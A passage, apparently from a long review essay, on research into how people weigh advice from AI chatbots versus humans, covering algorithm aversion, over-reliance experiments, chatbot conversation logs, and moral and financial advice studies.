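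They therefore asked their own participants to compare the model with the human forecaster on a five-point scale, where 3 meant the two were equally good and higher numbers favoured the human. The ratings for treating each student individually were 3.60 in one experiment and 3.48 in another. The ratings for treating each state individually were 2.94 and 2.89. People seem to think that a formula misses what is unique about a person, but they don't seem to think this about states. This belief cannot be the whole explanation for algorithm aversion, because people also lost confidence in the model when it was ranking states.

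In every experiment that included the question, participants also rated the human as better at learning from mistakes. That could explain why they judged the model more harshly. A person who makes a bad forecast may do better next time, whereas a fixed formula will keep making the same error.

People are also less willing to trust algorithms with moral and emotional judgments than with technical ones, partly because they think machines lack empathy and moral understanding. The worry about uniqueness, by contrast, is about accuracy. If the chatbot asked the woman about her medical history and used her answers, she would have less reason to think it had overlooked something about her. But someone deciding whether to leave a marriage may feel that it is not a machine's place to judge, however accurate its answer.

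### Algorithm appreciation

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported the opposite of aversion. In six experiments measuring the weight of advice, lay people gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person, even though they could not see how the algorithm worked. They still gave too little weight to advice in general. People can therefore underuse good advice from algorithms without resisting it more than advice from people.

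The two sets of results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants were also more confident in the model than in the human before they had seen any errors. People may start with high expectations of an algorithm and turn against it when they see it make mistakes. With a chatbot, this would depend on whether they notice the mistakes.

People may also judge an algorithm much more favourably when it is compared with a stranger than with themselves or a doctor. Participants were more likely to bet on the model against another participant than against themselves, though Dietvorst and colleagues warn against reading too much into comparisons between experiments. But *Advice from artificial intelligence*, a review, describes an experiment with the same airline task in which people correctly judged an algorithm's advice to be better than their own opinion.

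Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, try to reconcile the conflicting findings by looking at the nature of the task. They propose that people prefer AI only when they think both that it is more capable than humans and that the task does not call for personal treatment. They tested this on 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. When both conditions held, people favoured AI by 0.27 standard deviations. Otherwise, they favoured humans by 0.50. MIT Sloan gives two examples of tasks for which people tend to prefer AI, forecasting a product's sales and estimating a painting's age.

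This theory accounts for many conflicting results, but the evidence for it is less direct than it sounds. According to MIT Sloan, coders rated how capable AI would seem in each context and how much personal treatment the task needed, and their ratings may not match what the original participants thought. The theory also predicts resistance to AI on most subjects that people bring to chatbots, since health, careers and relationships all seem to call for personal treatment. But people may no longer see a chatbot as impersonal if it remembers what they told it last week.

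The most recent large meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), covers 440 results from two decades of experiments on 76,142 consumers. On average, consumers responded less favourably to AI by 0.21 standard deviations, a small effect. The effect has been shrinking and is close to zero in the most recent years, particularly for judgments of competence and performance.

The two meta-analyses seem to disagree about robots. Qin and colleagues found that appreciation was stronger for robots than for algorithms without a body, while *Not all AI is created equal* found that responses to robots were the most negative. Averages over such varied studies depend a good deal on which studies researchers include and how they classify them.

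### Nurses, financial advisers and chatbots

People still rate human professionals above AI when researchers ask. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) showed 1,502 US adults written conversations in which a fictional patient asked for advice. Participants read that the advice came from a licensed nurse, from an "AI nurse" trained on medical data or from ChatGPT. The questions included whether to eat eggs when trying to lower cholesterol and whether to go to an emergency room with chest discomfort.

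In *People trust human nurses more than AI* (Dolan, 2026), participants rated the credibility of advice on a five-point scale. The human nurse's advice averaged 3.53, ChatGPT's 3.21 and the AI nurse's 3.13. All three averages are above the scale's midpoint, so participants did not reject the AI's advice outright. Whether the advice matched common expectations (3.46 against 3.12) made about as much difference as who gave it.

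The experiment may overstate how much the source matters in ordinary life, because Landrum and colleagues removed anyone who could not correctly name the source. Everyone left had noticed the label. But the experiment could also understate the effect, since no participant was deciding about their own chest pain, and a frightened patient might care much more about having a human nurse.

A third scenario, about freezing eggs to preserve fertility, bears on the idea that machines do not belong in moral matters. Some participants read advice with a conservative or liberal slant. The researchers had expected participants to see the AI sources as less biased than the nurse, but participants did not, and the effect of the slant did not differ significantly between sources.

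People who were sceptical of medicine rated the human nurse as less competent and the AI nurse as more competent than other participants did. This result was exploratory, but it suggests that a preference for human advice depends partly on what people think of the humans. The Erb Institute's *Will people take advice from AI to make important decisions?* describes similar evidence from 2021. People preferred human experts to AI on both health and money, but more strongly on health. They were equally willing to follow AI in both areas, and the difference arose because they trusted doctors more than financial advisers.

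Zaino reports in *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI* that Eric So, Abigail Sussman and Fiona Yang found participants consistently rated human financial advisers as more competent than AI. But people were less willing to tell an adviser about money trouble caused by frivolous spending than by a medical emergency. People who ask a human adviser for help risk being judged, so someone can think a human adviser is more competent and still take an embarrassing question to a chatbot.

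### Clinicians who do worse than the AI alone

If people waste good advice from machines, a person with an AI should often do worse than the AI alone. Some trials with doctors have found this.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Those with access to GPT-4, an OpenAI model, had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only conventional resources, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so those with access would have scored higher by copying its answers.

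Some of the doctors may have asked GPT-4 only narrow questions and never received its full diagnosis, in which case they missed the advice rather than discounted it. The scores do not distinguish these doctors from any who saw the right answer and rejected it.

*From Tool to Teammate* (2025) tested a workflow that removes this possibility. Seventy clinicians and a customised GPT system each assessed the case, and the system then compared the two opinions in writing and pointed out where they disagreed. Clinicians averaged 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when they went first, compared with 75% with conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly higher than the clinicians who worked with it. A trial of this size could miss a real gap of five or eight points, so some underuse may remain. But the large gain over conventional resources suggests that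 much of the problem in 2024 was how doctors used the model rather than a settled dislike of its advice. This comparison is rough because the trials differed in other ways.

Doctors readily used a model's suggestions in another recent study, *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, in which 28 physicians diagnosed five cases of rare blood disease. Their scores rose significantly once they saw the model's candidate diagnoses, and the initial differences between junior doctors and specialists were no longer significant. With only seven doctors at each level of experience, the study could easily have missed real differences between the levels.

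The results in radiology are harder to interpret. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians did better overall with a model's advice than without it, but the benefit depended heavily on the form of the advice. The model's standard output raised their accuracy by five percentage points, with a margin of error from a loss of about two points to a gain of about 12. A gain this small could mean that physicians ignored good advice or that the advice was not good enough to help much.

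Some of the caution doctors learned toward AI may have been justified at the time. *Quo Vadis, AI-Empowered Doctor?* cites a review of 83 studies, covering models such as GPT-4 and PaLM 2. The models were right in 52.1% of cases, doing no better overall than physicians and considerably worse than expert physicians. A doctor who formed an opinion of AI when those models were current may now underrate newer ones.

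### What people say and what they do

The older evidence for this view comes from studies by Yaniv and by Dietvorst and colleagues, who paid people for accuracy and recorded their choices. The results therefore do not depend on what participants said they would do. The view explains well why even excellent advice moves people less than it should, and why people can lose confidence in an adviser whose mistakes are smaller than their own.

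Recent evidence for a preference for human advisers relies much more on ratings of imagined advice. It isn't obvious which way this biases the results. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, a summary of another meta-analysis, reports that people prefer human advice when they must decide whether to follow it, but show no significant preference when they only evaluate it. Qin and colleagues likewise found that appreciation of AI was stronger in attitudes than in behaviour. These findings suggest that questionnaires overstate people's openness to AI. But *Not all AI is created equal* found that aversion to AI shrinks as experiments become more realistic, which would mean that artificial experiments exaggerate it.

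The nurse experiment doesn't fit neatly with either pattern, because its participants preferred the human even though they were only evaluating advice to someone else. Health may be an exception, or people may easily imagine themselves as the patient.

Many people consult chatbots about their health, although most of them have presumably seen one make a mistake. This counts against the idea that people avoid AI advisers. But they may still give the answers too little weight, as Yaniv's students did with the advice they were given.

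## The case that people accept AI advice too readily

On this view, people tend to adopt a machine's answer without doing the checks they would otherwise have done, so they repeat its mistakes.

### From automation bias to cognitive surrender

The concern began with automated aids in fields such as aviation and medicine. Automation bias means letting a machine's output replace one's own checking, and it leads to two kinds of error. One is an error of omission, such as a pilot overlooking a failing engine because no alarm has sounded. The other is an error of commission, such as a doctor accepting a program's diagnosis although the test results in front of him contradict it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) cites older findings that people scrutinise an aid less as they come to trust it, and that they make fewer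 errors of commission when held accountable for accuracy.

An alarm leaves much of the thinking to the user, whereas a chatbot can supply a whole answer and an argument for it. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, argue that this calls for a new theory. Psychologists often divide thinking into fast intuition (System 1) and slow deliberation (System 2), and Shaw and Nave add AI as System 3. They call adopting AI output with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task, such as the arithmetic, but keeps thinking about the rest. They also consider it broader than automation bias, because the person stops deliberating altogether. That difference is slight, since someone who lets a machine replace her own checking has also stopped deliberating.

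In an early experiment on over-reliance, *Trust and reliance on AI*, Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024) paid people according to their decisions, which could also affect others. Participants followed AI advice even when it contradicted the available information and their own assessment, often at a cost to themselves and to third parties. Klingbeil and colleagues concluded that merely knowing that advice came from an AI made people over-rely on it. That effect now seems less likely to be general, because the most recent large meta-analysis found a slight average aversion to AI.

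The newer experiments don't compare AI with human advisers. They test whether people notice when an AI is wrong.

### Puzzles with an unreliable chatbot

Shaw and Nave used seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known question from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

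In the first of three experiments, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to about half the questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest. It added a short explanation to each answer.

People working alone got 46% of the questions right. People with access to the chatbot got 71% right when it was correct and 31% when it was wrong. These averages include the nearly half of questions where they never opened the chat. When they did open it, they followed correct advice 93% of the time and wrong advice 80% of the time.

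The gap between these two rates is a rough measure of how well people could tell right advice from wrong. It was 13 points in the first experiment, and it changed a good deal with the conditions in the other two:

| Experiment and condition | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 |
| 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 |
| 2, 30 seconds per question | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 |
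| 3, no reward or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 |
| 3, reward and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 |

Even a 13-point gap may overstate how well people judged the advice. Someone who had solved the puzzle before opening the chat would accept a right answer and reject a wrong one just by comparing it with their own.

The 80% figure includes many participants who would have made the same mistake alone, because the chatbot's wrong answers were ones that people often give without help. Shaw and Nave did not record a first answer, so the figure measures over-reliance only in the broad sense, which counts any acceptance of wrong advice.

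The fall in accuracy is a better measure of the harm the advice did. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points overall, but it could mislead people only if they opened the chat. They did so on 53% of the questions where the advice was wrong, so the drop on those they opened it for was about 27 points. By the same reasoning, right advice raised accuracy by about 46 points where people opened the chat. Participants with the chatbot got about 51% of their answers right, slightly more than people who worked alone, even though half of its advice was wrong.

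With the chatbot, people's confidence rose more than their accuracy. On a scale from 0 to 100, people with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 on average and people without it at 65, but the two groups' accuracy differed by only about five points. Participants who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong advice, and people who scored higher on a two-minute intelligence test were less likely to follow it. Both findings are correlations, so they don't show what caused the difference.

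### Time pressure, rewards and feedback

In the second experiment, 485 people could use the chatbot on every question but one, and about half of them had only 30 seconds per question. On the question without the chatbot, the deadline lowered accuracy from 47% to 33%. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, the deadline lowered accuracy from 80% to 71% when the advice was right and from 20% to 12% when it was wrong. Even with the deadline, users who got right advice did much better than people who worked alone without one. But these users had chosen to consult the chatbot, so they may have differed from other participants in other ways.

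The deadline made people worse at correcting the chatbot. Across all three experiments, Shaw and Nave found that people who received wrong advice rejected it and gave the right answer 20% of the time. Under time pressure, they did so only 6% of the time. People opened the chat on 50% of questions with a deadline and 54% without one.

In the third experiment, 450 people answered under similar conditions without a deadline. Some earned $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each question whether they had been right. This group rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% among those who got neither reward nor feedback. They also accepted right advice slightly more often, so they were better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more suspicious.

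In Shaw and Nave's experiment, participants who received payments and feedback still followed the chatbot's wrong advice in most cases. Their accuracy was 46% when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64% when they had to answer without it. Because these participants received both payments and feedback, the experiment cannot separate the effect of trying harder from the effect of learning that the chatbot made mistakes.

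This time participants rated their confidence after every answer. Their confidence averaged 82 when the chatbot was available and 78 when it was not, and it did not differ significantly between questions where the advice was right and questions where it was wrong. People apparently feel about as sure after being misled as after being helped, so their confidence is a poor sign that the advice was sound.

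### Questions people would otherwise leave unanswered

Marcoccia and colleagues studied whether access to AI makes people less willing to say "I don't know". Their preprint reports five experiments with 3,132 people, who answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that people rarely describe in writing online, because a language model trained mostly on online text would probably invent an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time.

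Participants could always decline to answer. In the first experiment, people without AI declined on 36% of questions and people who could consult it declined on 6%. The AI had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so in a replication the researchers showed recorded answers instead, and the shares were 44% and 3%. The remaining experiments also used recorded answers and compared people with and without money at stake:

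| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In the second experiment, participants had to rate their confidence after each answer. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that this encouraged guessing, which would explain why so few people declined to answer even without AI. In the third, they dropped the ratings and reminded people of the stakes before every question. In the fourth, the AI's answer appeared automatically, and people declined about as rarely as when they had to ask for it.

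When money was at stake, a correct answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one lost 10 cents and declining to answer cost nothing. Answering therefore pays on average only when a person is more than 50% likely to be right. In the second experiment, average confidence in this condition was 38 out of 100 without AI and 74 with it. If these ratings are read as probabilities, people with AI were sensible to answer given their confidence, but that confidence was much too high.

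It would also have cost them money. In the third experiment, the average participant with AI would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions, nearly as much as the £0.30 fee for taking part. The average participant without AI would have lost about 3 cents.

In the third experiment, people consulted the AI on an average of 4.5 of the six questions when money was at stake and 5.3 when it was not. Money also raised the accuracy of people with access to AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of money on how often people declined to answer, but the data did not support this. Money raised the share of declined questions only slightly, whether or not people had AI. Marcoccia and colleagues infer that AI changes people's willingness to use their own judgment rather than their ability to use it.

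IBM's online magazine, Think, quotes Capraro as saying that participants seemed to be "outsourcing the judgment altogether" instead of weighing a second opinion. He and his coauthors contrast this with the older finding that people move only about a third of the way towards another person's advice. The comparison is loose because participants in the older experiments usually began with their own estimate, whereas someone who has no idea what colour a turtle was has nothing to weigh against the AI's answer. To show that people defer more to AI than to other people, the researchers would need to tell participants that the same wrong answers came from a human.

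### Were people wrong to follow the advice?

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants cannot have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the advice was nearly always wrong, but participants didn't know it was. The researchers never showed them the model's name, and people used to good answers from chatbots had some reason to expect them here. When Marcoccia and colleagues put the same questions to newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. Following a source that is usually right can be the best policy for someone who cannot recognise its mistakes.

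It also isn't obviously a failing to stop saying "I don't know" after looking something up. Someone who finds the turtle's colour in a film guide will also give an answer, and will be wrong if the guide is wrong. The experiments had no comparison group using a search engine or a reference book, so they don't show that AI answers remove doubt more than other sources do.

The fall in accuracy is harder to excuse. Without money at stake, people got 27.5% of the answers right on their own and 9.2% with AI. As Marcoccia and colleagues point out, some participants must have given up answers that they knew or could have worked out. This is over-reliance in the strict sense. The scoring may have exaggerated the fall a little, because the researchers accepted vague answers. When the question was which vehicle a character drives, "a car" counted as correct, whereas someone who copied the AI's "Fiat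 500" presumably got no credit.

Blank responses and random typing also counted as "I don't know", so some of the people who "suspended judgment" without AI may have just been skipping questions. Uninterested participants who were shown an AI answer could copy it instead.

### Who opens the chat

People who consult a chatbot may be those least sure of the answer. If so, even if they often followed its advice, that would be weak evidence about people in general. *Measuring the effect of mental workload and explanations on appropriate AI reliance* (2024) gives some reason to take this seriously, because its participants relied on AI appropriately for easy decisions but tended to over-rely on it for hard ones.

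A rough calculation from Shaw and Nave's first experiment suggests that people did not open the chat mainly on questions they would have got wrong. When the chatbot was right, people answered 71% of questions correctly. They opened the chat on 54% of questions and followed it on 93% of those, which accounts for about 50 of the 71 percentage points. The other 21 points must come from the 46% of questions on which they left the chat closed, so they got about 45% of those right, almost exactly what people scored with no chatbot. If they had mostly used the chat where they needed it, they should have done better on the questions they answered without it.

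They may still have felt less sure when they opened it, since these puzzles are designed to make wrong answers feel right. The fourth experiment avoids this problem for the film questions, because everyone in the AI groups saw the advice whether they wanted it or not.

Shaw and Nave's results also give some support to the opposite view, that people use AI too little. In the first experiment, participants ignored the chatbot on nearly half the questions and got more than half of those wrong. When the chatbot had the right answer, they adopted it only about half the time, mostly because they never asked for it. People can consult an adviser too rarely and still follow its advice too readily when they do.

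### Planted errors and small stakes

Chatbots in ordinary use are wrong far less than half the time on most simple questions, so the average losses in these experiments are a poor estimate of the harm AI advice does. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, right advice raised people's scores by 25 points and wrong advice lowered them by 14. If people responded the same way however accurate the chatbot was, access to it would help on average as long as it was right a little more than a third of the time.

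Shaw and Nave agree that cognitive surrender "is not inherently irrational" and that deferring to a statistically better system can be the best choice. They use their third experiment to answer the objection that people were merely trusting a source they thought reliable. Participants received feedback showing when they had answered wrongly, which should have weakened any deference based on a belief in the chatbot's accuracy. Deference did fall, but people still followed most of the wrong advice. This is fairly good evidence of over-reliance, although participants had little time to learn over seven questions and could not predict which of the chatbot's answers would be wrong without solving the puzzles themselves.

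Marcoccia and colleagues accept that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right. People might follow a more accurate AI even more. Older research on automation suggests that people check its output less as they come to trust it. If so, someone who has had a hundred good answers may be less likely to catch the next bad one than a participant whose chatbot is wrong half the time.

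It is also unclear how far the results apply to decisions with serious consequences. Only small sums were at stake, though even these led Marcoccia and colleagues' participants to consult the AI less and answer more accurately. Shaw and Nave's participants, who could gain money but not lose it, rejected wrong advice more often when payment was combined with feedback. A person who asks a chatbot about a persistent cough has much more to lose, which should make her more careful, but care will help her only if she can find out where the chatbot went wrong. Anyone can check an answer to the bat-and-ball problem by adding up the prices, but she may have no way to check the chatbot's answer about her symptoms.

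Calling the behaviour "surrender" also goes beyond what the experiments directly measured. Shaw and Nave counted every case where someone opened the chat and adopted its wrong answer as surrender. This happened in 73% of the cases where people received wrong advice. Some of those people may have read the explanation carefully and found it convincing, and others may have reached the same wrong answer before they asked. The final answers show that people failed to correct the chatbot, but they don't measure how hard people tried.

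### How often people question a chatbot in real conversations

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined two large collections of chatbot conversations from 2025 or earlier that users had shared publicly or agreed to release. They paired each answer with the user's next message and kept the 368,644 pairs in which the user replied to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. A language model then sorted the replies into three groups. Asking "What is your source?" counted as checking, disputing the answer or offering a correction counted as challenging, and carrying on without doing either counted as accepting.

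Users checked or challenged 28.7% of these answers. Biswas and Lin also looked at conversations with at least five such exchanges. In the tenth where users questioned the largest share of answers, they questioned at least 71%. About 14% of conversations that began with a technical problem were in this group, compared with 5% of those that began with a writing task. People with technical problems may question more because they can often see at once that a suggested fix has failed.

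The answers usually gave users little help in checking them. Only 1.3% contained a web address, while about 32% appealed to research, experts or some other authority. The 32% figure comes from automatic word-matching, and a small manual check suggested that about a third of the matches were mistaken. Even so, chatbots seem to have mentioned evidence far more often than they linked to it.

The 28.7% is not comparable with the 20% of wrong answers that participants rejected in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, because the logs do not show which answers were wrong. A rate of 28.7% could be more than enough if users mostly questioned bad answers, but it would protect them poorly if they questioned answers more or less at random. Users can also be too sceptical and talk a chatbot out of a correct answer.

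Logs probably miss much of the checking that users do. A user who follows a link, asks a doctor or searches elsewhere counts as accepting the advice if her next message moves on. But asking the chatbot "Are you sure?" counts as checking, even though it is a weak check. Biswas and Lin also had one person review a sample of the replies labelled as checking or challenging. The reviewer agreed with about nine in ten labels, but nobody measured how many instances the model had missed.

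For advice, the most important gap in the analysis is that it leaves out every answer to which the user did not reply. The figures therefore omit both a woman who reads that her cough will pass, closes the chat and stays at home, and one who closes it because she thinks the answer is nonsense. Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude also doesn't show what people do next. Researchers can find that out only by contacting people afterwards, as the UK AI Security Institute did in a trial of AI advice.

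## The case that people judge the advice and not the adviser

In several recent experiments, it made little difference whether people thought advice came from an AI or a person, or how much they said they trusted AI. Rather than resisting or giving in to a machine because of what it was, they seemed to accept each answer if they found it good enough. If that is how people behave, the woman with the cough may say she would much rather ask a nurse, and still do what the chatbot suggests because its answer sounds sensible.

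### The same advice from a philosopher and a chatbot

The most detailed evidence comes from *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026), which reports three experiments on everyday moral dilemmas with participants in the UK. In one dilemma, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to their uncle for $200 and then finds they could get $300 online.

In the first experiment, 189 people read six dilemmas, each followed by four sentences of advice. For some participants the advice always favored the altruistic choice, such as keeping the promise to the uncle, and for others it always favored the egoistic one. Some thought ChatGPT had written the advice and others thought it came from Frederick Shields, who had a PhD in philosophy, but GPT-4o had written all of it. Participants marked what they thought should be done on a scale from −50 (egoistic) to 50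 (altruistic).

People who read egoistic advice gave answers about 13 points more egoistic than people who read altruistic advice, and this gap did not differ significantly between advice attributed to a philosopher and advice attributed to ChatGPT. Yet participants rated the philosopher's moral advice as more reliable than ChatGPT's (58 versus 51 out of 100). They also found the philosopher more trustworthy, but only when the advice was altruistic.

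The experiment was too small to show that the two sources had equal influence. In the published figures, their influence differed by about two points, with a margin of error of about 11 points either way, so the experiment could have missed a difference almost as large as the effect of the advice itself.

In an earlier experiment, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) found that ChatGPT's advice also shifted people's judgments about the trolley problem, in which someone must decide whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Landes and colleagues chose milder dilemmas because people might really ask a chatbot about them.

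### An adviser with a bad record

People might ignore the label "AI" but still care how good a particular AI has been. In their second experiment, Landes and colleagues asked 490 people to try out a chatbot called AdviceAI, supposedly to help its makers improve it. Participants first answered a dilemma about a laptop or a used car. They then asked AdviceAI two questions of their own and read its advice on another dilemma.

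AdviceAI was really GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to give some people useful advice and others useless advice. When one participant asked about teammates who weren't doing their share of a project, the useless version recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three kinds of potted plant. Finally, everyone saw the original dilemma again, with sensible advice from the first experiment, and gave a second answer.

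Participants noticed the difference in quality. On a scale from −50 to 50, they rated the useful version's advice at 38 and the useless version's at −33, and at the end they said they were more willing to follow the useful version. But it had no more influence on their answers. Egoistic and altruistic advice pushed people's answers about 24 points apart with the useful version and about 29 points apart with the useless one, which was not a significant difference. The margin of error suggests that a good record added no more than about five points to the advice's effect.

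Participants in the moral experiment could read the advice and see that it made sense. Dietvorst and colleagues' finding that people lost confidence in a statistical model after seeing its mistakes seems to conflict with the moral experiment's result, but the model's forecasts were bare numbers, so people could judge them only by the model's record.

The improvement in AdviceAI was also very obvious. After the last piece of advice, participants' rating of the useless version rose from −33 to about 1, so they may have concluded that it was now working properly. In ordinary life, a chatbot with a bad record is more likely to always sound sensible but often be wrong, and the experiment did not test how people respond to that.

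Participants trusted AdviceAI more when it gave altruistic advice, but egoistic advice changed their answers more (by 22 points on average, compared with 15). This may be another gap between trust and influence, but a simpler possibility is that most people already leaned towards the altruistic answer, as they did in the next experiment, so altruistic advice had less room to move them.

### Good reasons, no reasons and absurd reasons

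The third experiment tested whether the reasons in the advice persuaded people. All 663 participants used the useful version of AdviceAI and then read advice to choose the egoistic option. One group got the same good reasons as before, such as what the extra $100 could pay for. Another got a recommendation without reasons, followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma to make the advice equally long. A third got absurd reasons, including the feelings of sentient laptops and the predictions of fortune-telling squirrels.

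A recommendation without reasons moved people about 7 points towards the egoistic option. The published averages imply a shift of about 10 points when the recommendation came with good reasons, which was not significantly more. When the reasons were absurd, people shifted about 7 points in the opposite direction. Landes and colleagues had not predicted this backfire and advise caution about it. No group answered twice without advice, so some of the movement may have come from people reconsidering their answers.

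Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to the AI, but decide whether to do so one answer at a time. They call this deference "not blind" because they think the recommendation itself persuades people unless they notice something clearly wrong with it. They compare it to how people treat an email an AI has drafted for them, which they may check just enough to see that it will do. They also cite a second experiment by Krügel and colleagues (2026), in which adding a short justification did not make advice on a sacrificial dilemma more persuasive.

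Participants did not see themselves as deferring to the AI. They mostly said it had not affected their answers, and those who read good reasons reported more rethinking than those who read none. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Anthropic Just Gave You a Reason to Stop Working With AI* reports a similar result from an Anthropic study, in which people moved towards an AI's choice but believed they had made up their own minds.

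### Deferring or weighing reasons

Landes and colleagues looked for two signs of deference. One was that people would be more influenced by an adviser they thought better of, but the first two experiments found no evidence of this. The other was that a recommendation would persuade people as well without reasons as with them. Their case for deference therefore rests mostly on the third experiment, which found no significant difference between recommendations with good reasons and those with none.

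That failure is not strong evidence that reasons made no difference. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that good reasons could have added as much as about seven points, enough to double the effect of the recommendation alone.

Even if the two effects were equal, people who got no reasons may have supplied their own. Everyone can see that $300 is more than $200, so the "good reasons" added little to what participants already knew. A recommendation to sell online, even without reasons, may have led some people to reconsider how much the money mattered and change their minds on that basis. Others may have skimmed the good reasons and deferred to the advice. Both groups would have given the same kind of answer, so the experiment can't show who weighed reasons and who deferred.

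People's response to absurd reasons doesn't settle the question either. Someone who defers to the chatbot might stop when it talks about squirrels, taking this as a sign that it is malfunctioning, while someone who weighs its reasons would find none worth considering. Neither explanation predicts that people would move away from the advice, unless they also suspect that an option supported by such bad arguments must be bad.

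A better test would give participants reasons they could not have come up with on their own, such as a fact about the uncle that the dilemma leaves out. Researchers could also give them a new dilemma in which the same reasons favour the opposite choice. Participants who had deferred would have only the old recommendation, without the weighed reasons that others could apply to the new case.

The distinction matters to Landes and colleagues because they think people should not settle moral questions by deferring, a claim that philosophers dispute. It matters less for predicting what people will do, because in either case participants accepted advice that seemed reasonable and took little notice of the adviser's reputation.

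### Investment advice with money at stake

Participants in these moral experiments had nothing to gain or lose by their answers. Andreas Kappes and colleagues (2026), at City St George's, University of London, tested financial advice with real money at stake. According to the Ukrainian news outlet Ракурс (*Неприязнь до штучного інтелекту не зменшує його впливу на людей*), more than 1,250 participants said whether they would prefer advice from a human or an AI and made an investment decision. They then received a recommendation from one or the other, chosen at random, and could change their decision. Most preferred human advice, but the AI's advice influenced their decisions just as much.

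The researchers suggest that disliking AI affects whom people want to ask but has little effect on what they do with the answer. They compare this to learning styles, where a person may prefer watching videos but learn better from reading.

*AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, a 2023 poster by Musso and Kappes, reports two earlier experiments, apparently from the same project. In one, 138 people made 32 investments each, and in the other, 578 people made 26 each. The average weight of advice was 0.43, with no difference between AI and human advisers. But participants had only a mild preference for humans, averaging 57 on a scale from 0 (strong preference for AI) to 100 (strong preference for humans), where 50 meant indifference. Such a weak preference would probably have had little effect on behaviour anyway.

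People with strong preferences did give more weight to the adviser they preferred, but Musso (2024), summarising the same two experiments, concludes that people's preferences and their use of advice are largely independent. People's stated intention to take advice from a source predicted their behaviour better than their preference between sources did, so what people say about AI can be informative if researchers ask what they intend to do.

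Merkle (2025), in *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice*, found an even larger gap between preference and behaviour. In three experiments with money at stake and 1,176 participants, people followed ChatGPT's investment recommendations more often than a financial professional's. Yet when they could choose an adviser, most chose the professional. Algorithm aversion may therefore keep people from consulting an AI but have little effect on those who have already read its answer. The aversion would still matter a great deal in practice, because an AI's advice cannot influence people who never ask for it.

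These results may differ from some older ones partly because participants had money at stake. University of Auckland's *Do people trust AI on financial decisions?* (2024) describes research in which people relied less on financial forecasts when told that AI was involved, but those participants were responding to imagined scenarios. When money depends on the answer, people have more reason to set aside a general dislike of AI and look at the recommendation itself.

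However, people can look at the recommendation itself and still misjudge it. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), people chose between two fictional index funds, one strictly better than the other. The study had 3,700 participants, according to the University of Bayreuth's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026). A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by more than 20 percentage points, while one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30 points.

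The chatbot had just as much influence when participants thought a bank had provided it and knew that the bank had an interest in their choice. This supports the idea that people pay little attention to the adviser, even when they should. But if participants had judged the advice well, they would have compared the funds and rejected the worse one. Whether people find advice good enough seems to depend partly on how convincing it sounds, so they can judge the advice and not the adviser and still rely on it far more than they should.

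Human advisers with a financial incentive also steered people towards the fund they promoted, but Greubel and colleagues found them significantly less effective than the chatbot. This doesn't show that people prefer machines, because people who judged only the advice would also have followed the chatbot more often if it made a better case.

### Talking over a donation

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) includes a donation experiment in which about 420 people decided how they would divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation if they won it. Some first talked it over in a live text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some talked to another participant, and some decided without advice. The researchers told participants truthfully whether their adviser was a human or an AI.

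People in this study rated the AI as more trustworthy and more rational than the human, in both cases by more than 0.9 standard deviations. But average donations did not differ significantly between people who talked to the AI (£25.80), people who talked to a person (£28.30) and people who got no advice (£30.40).

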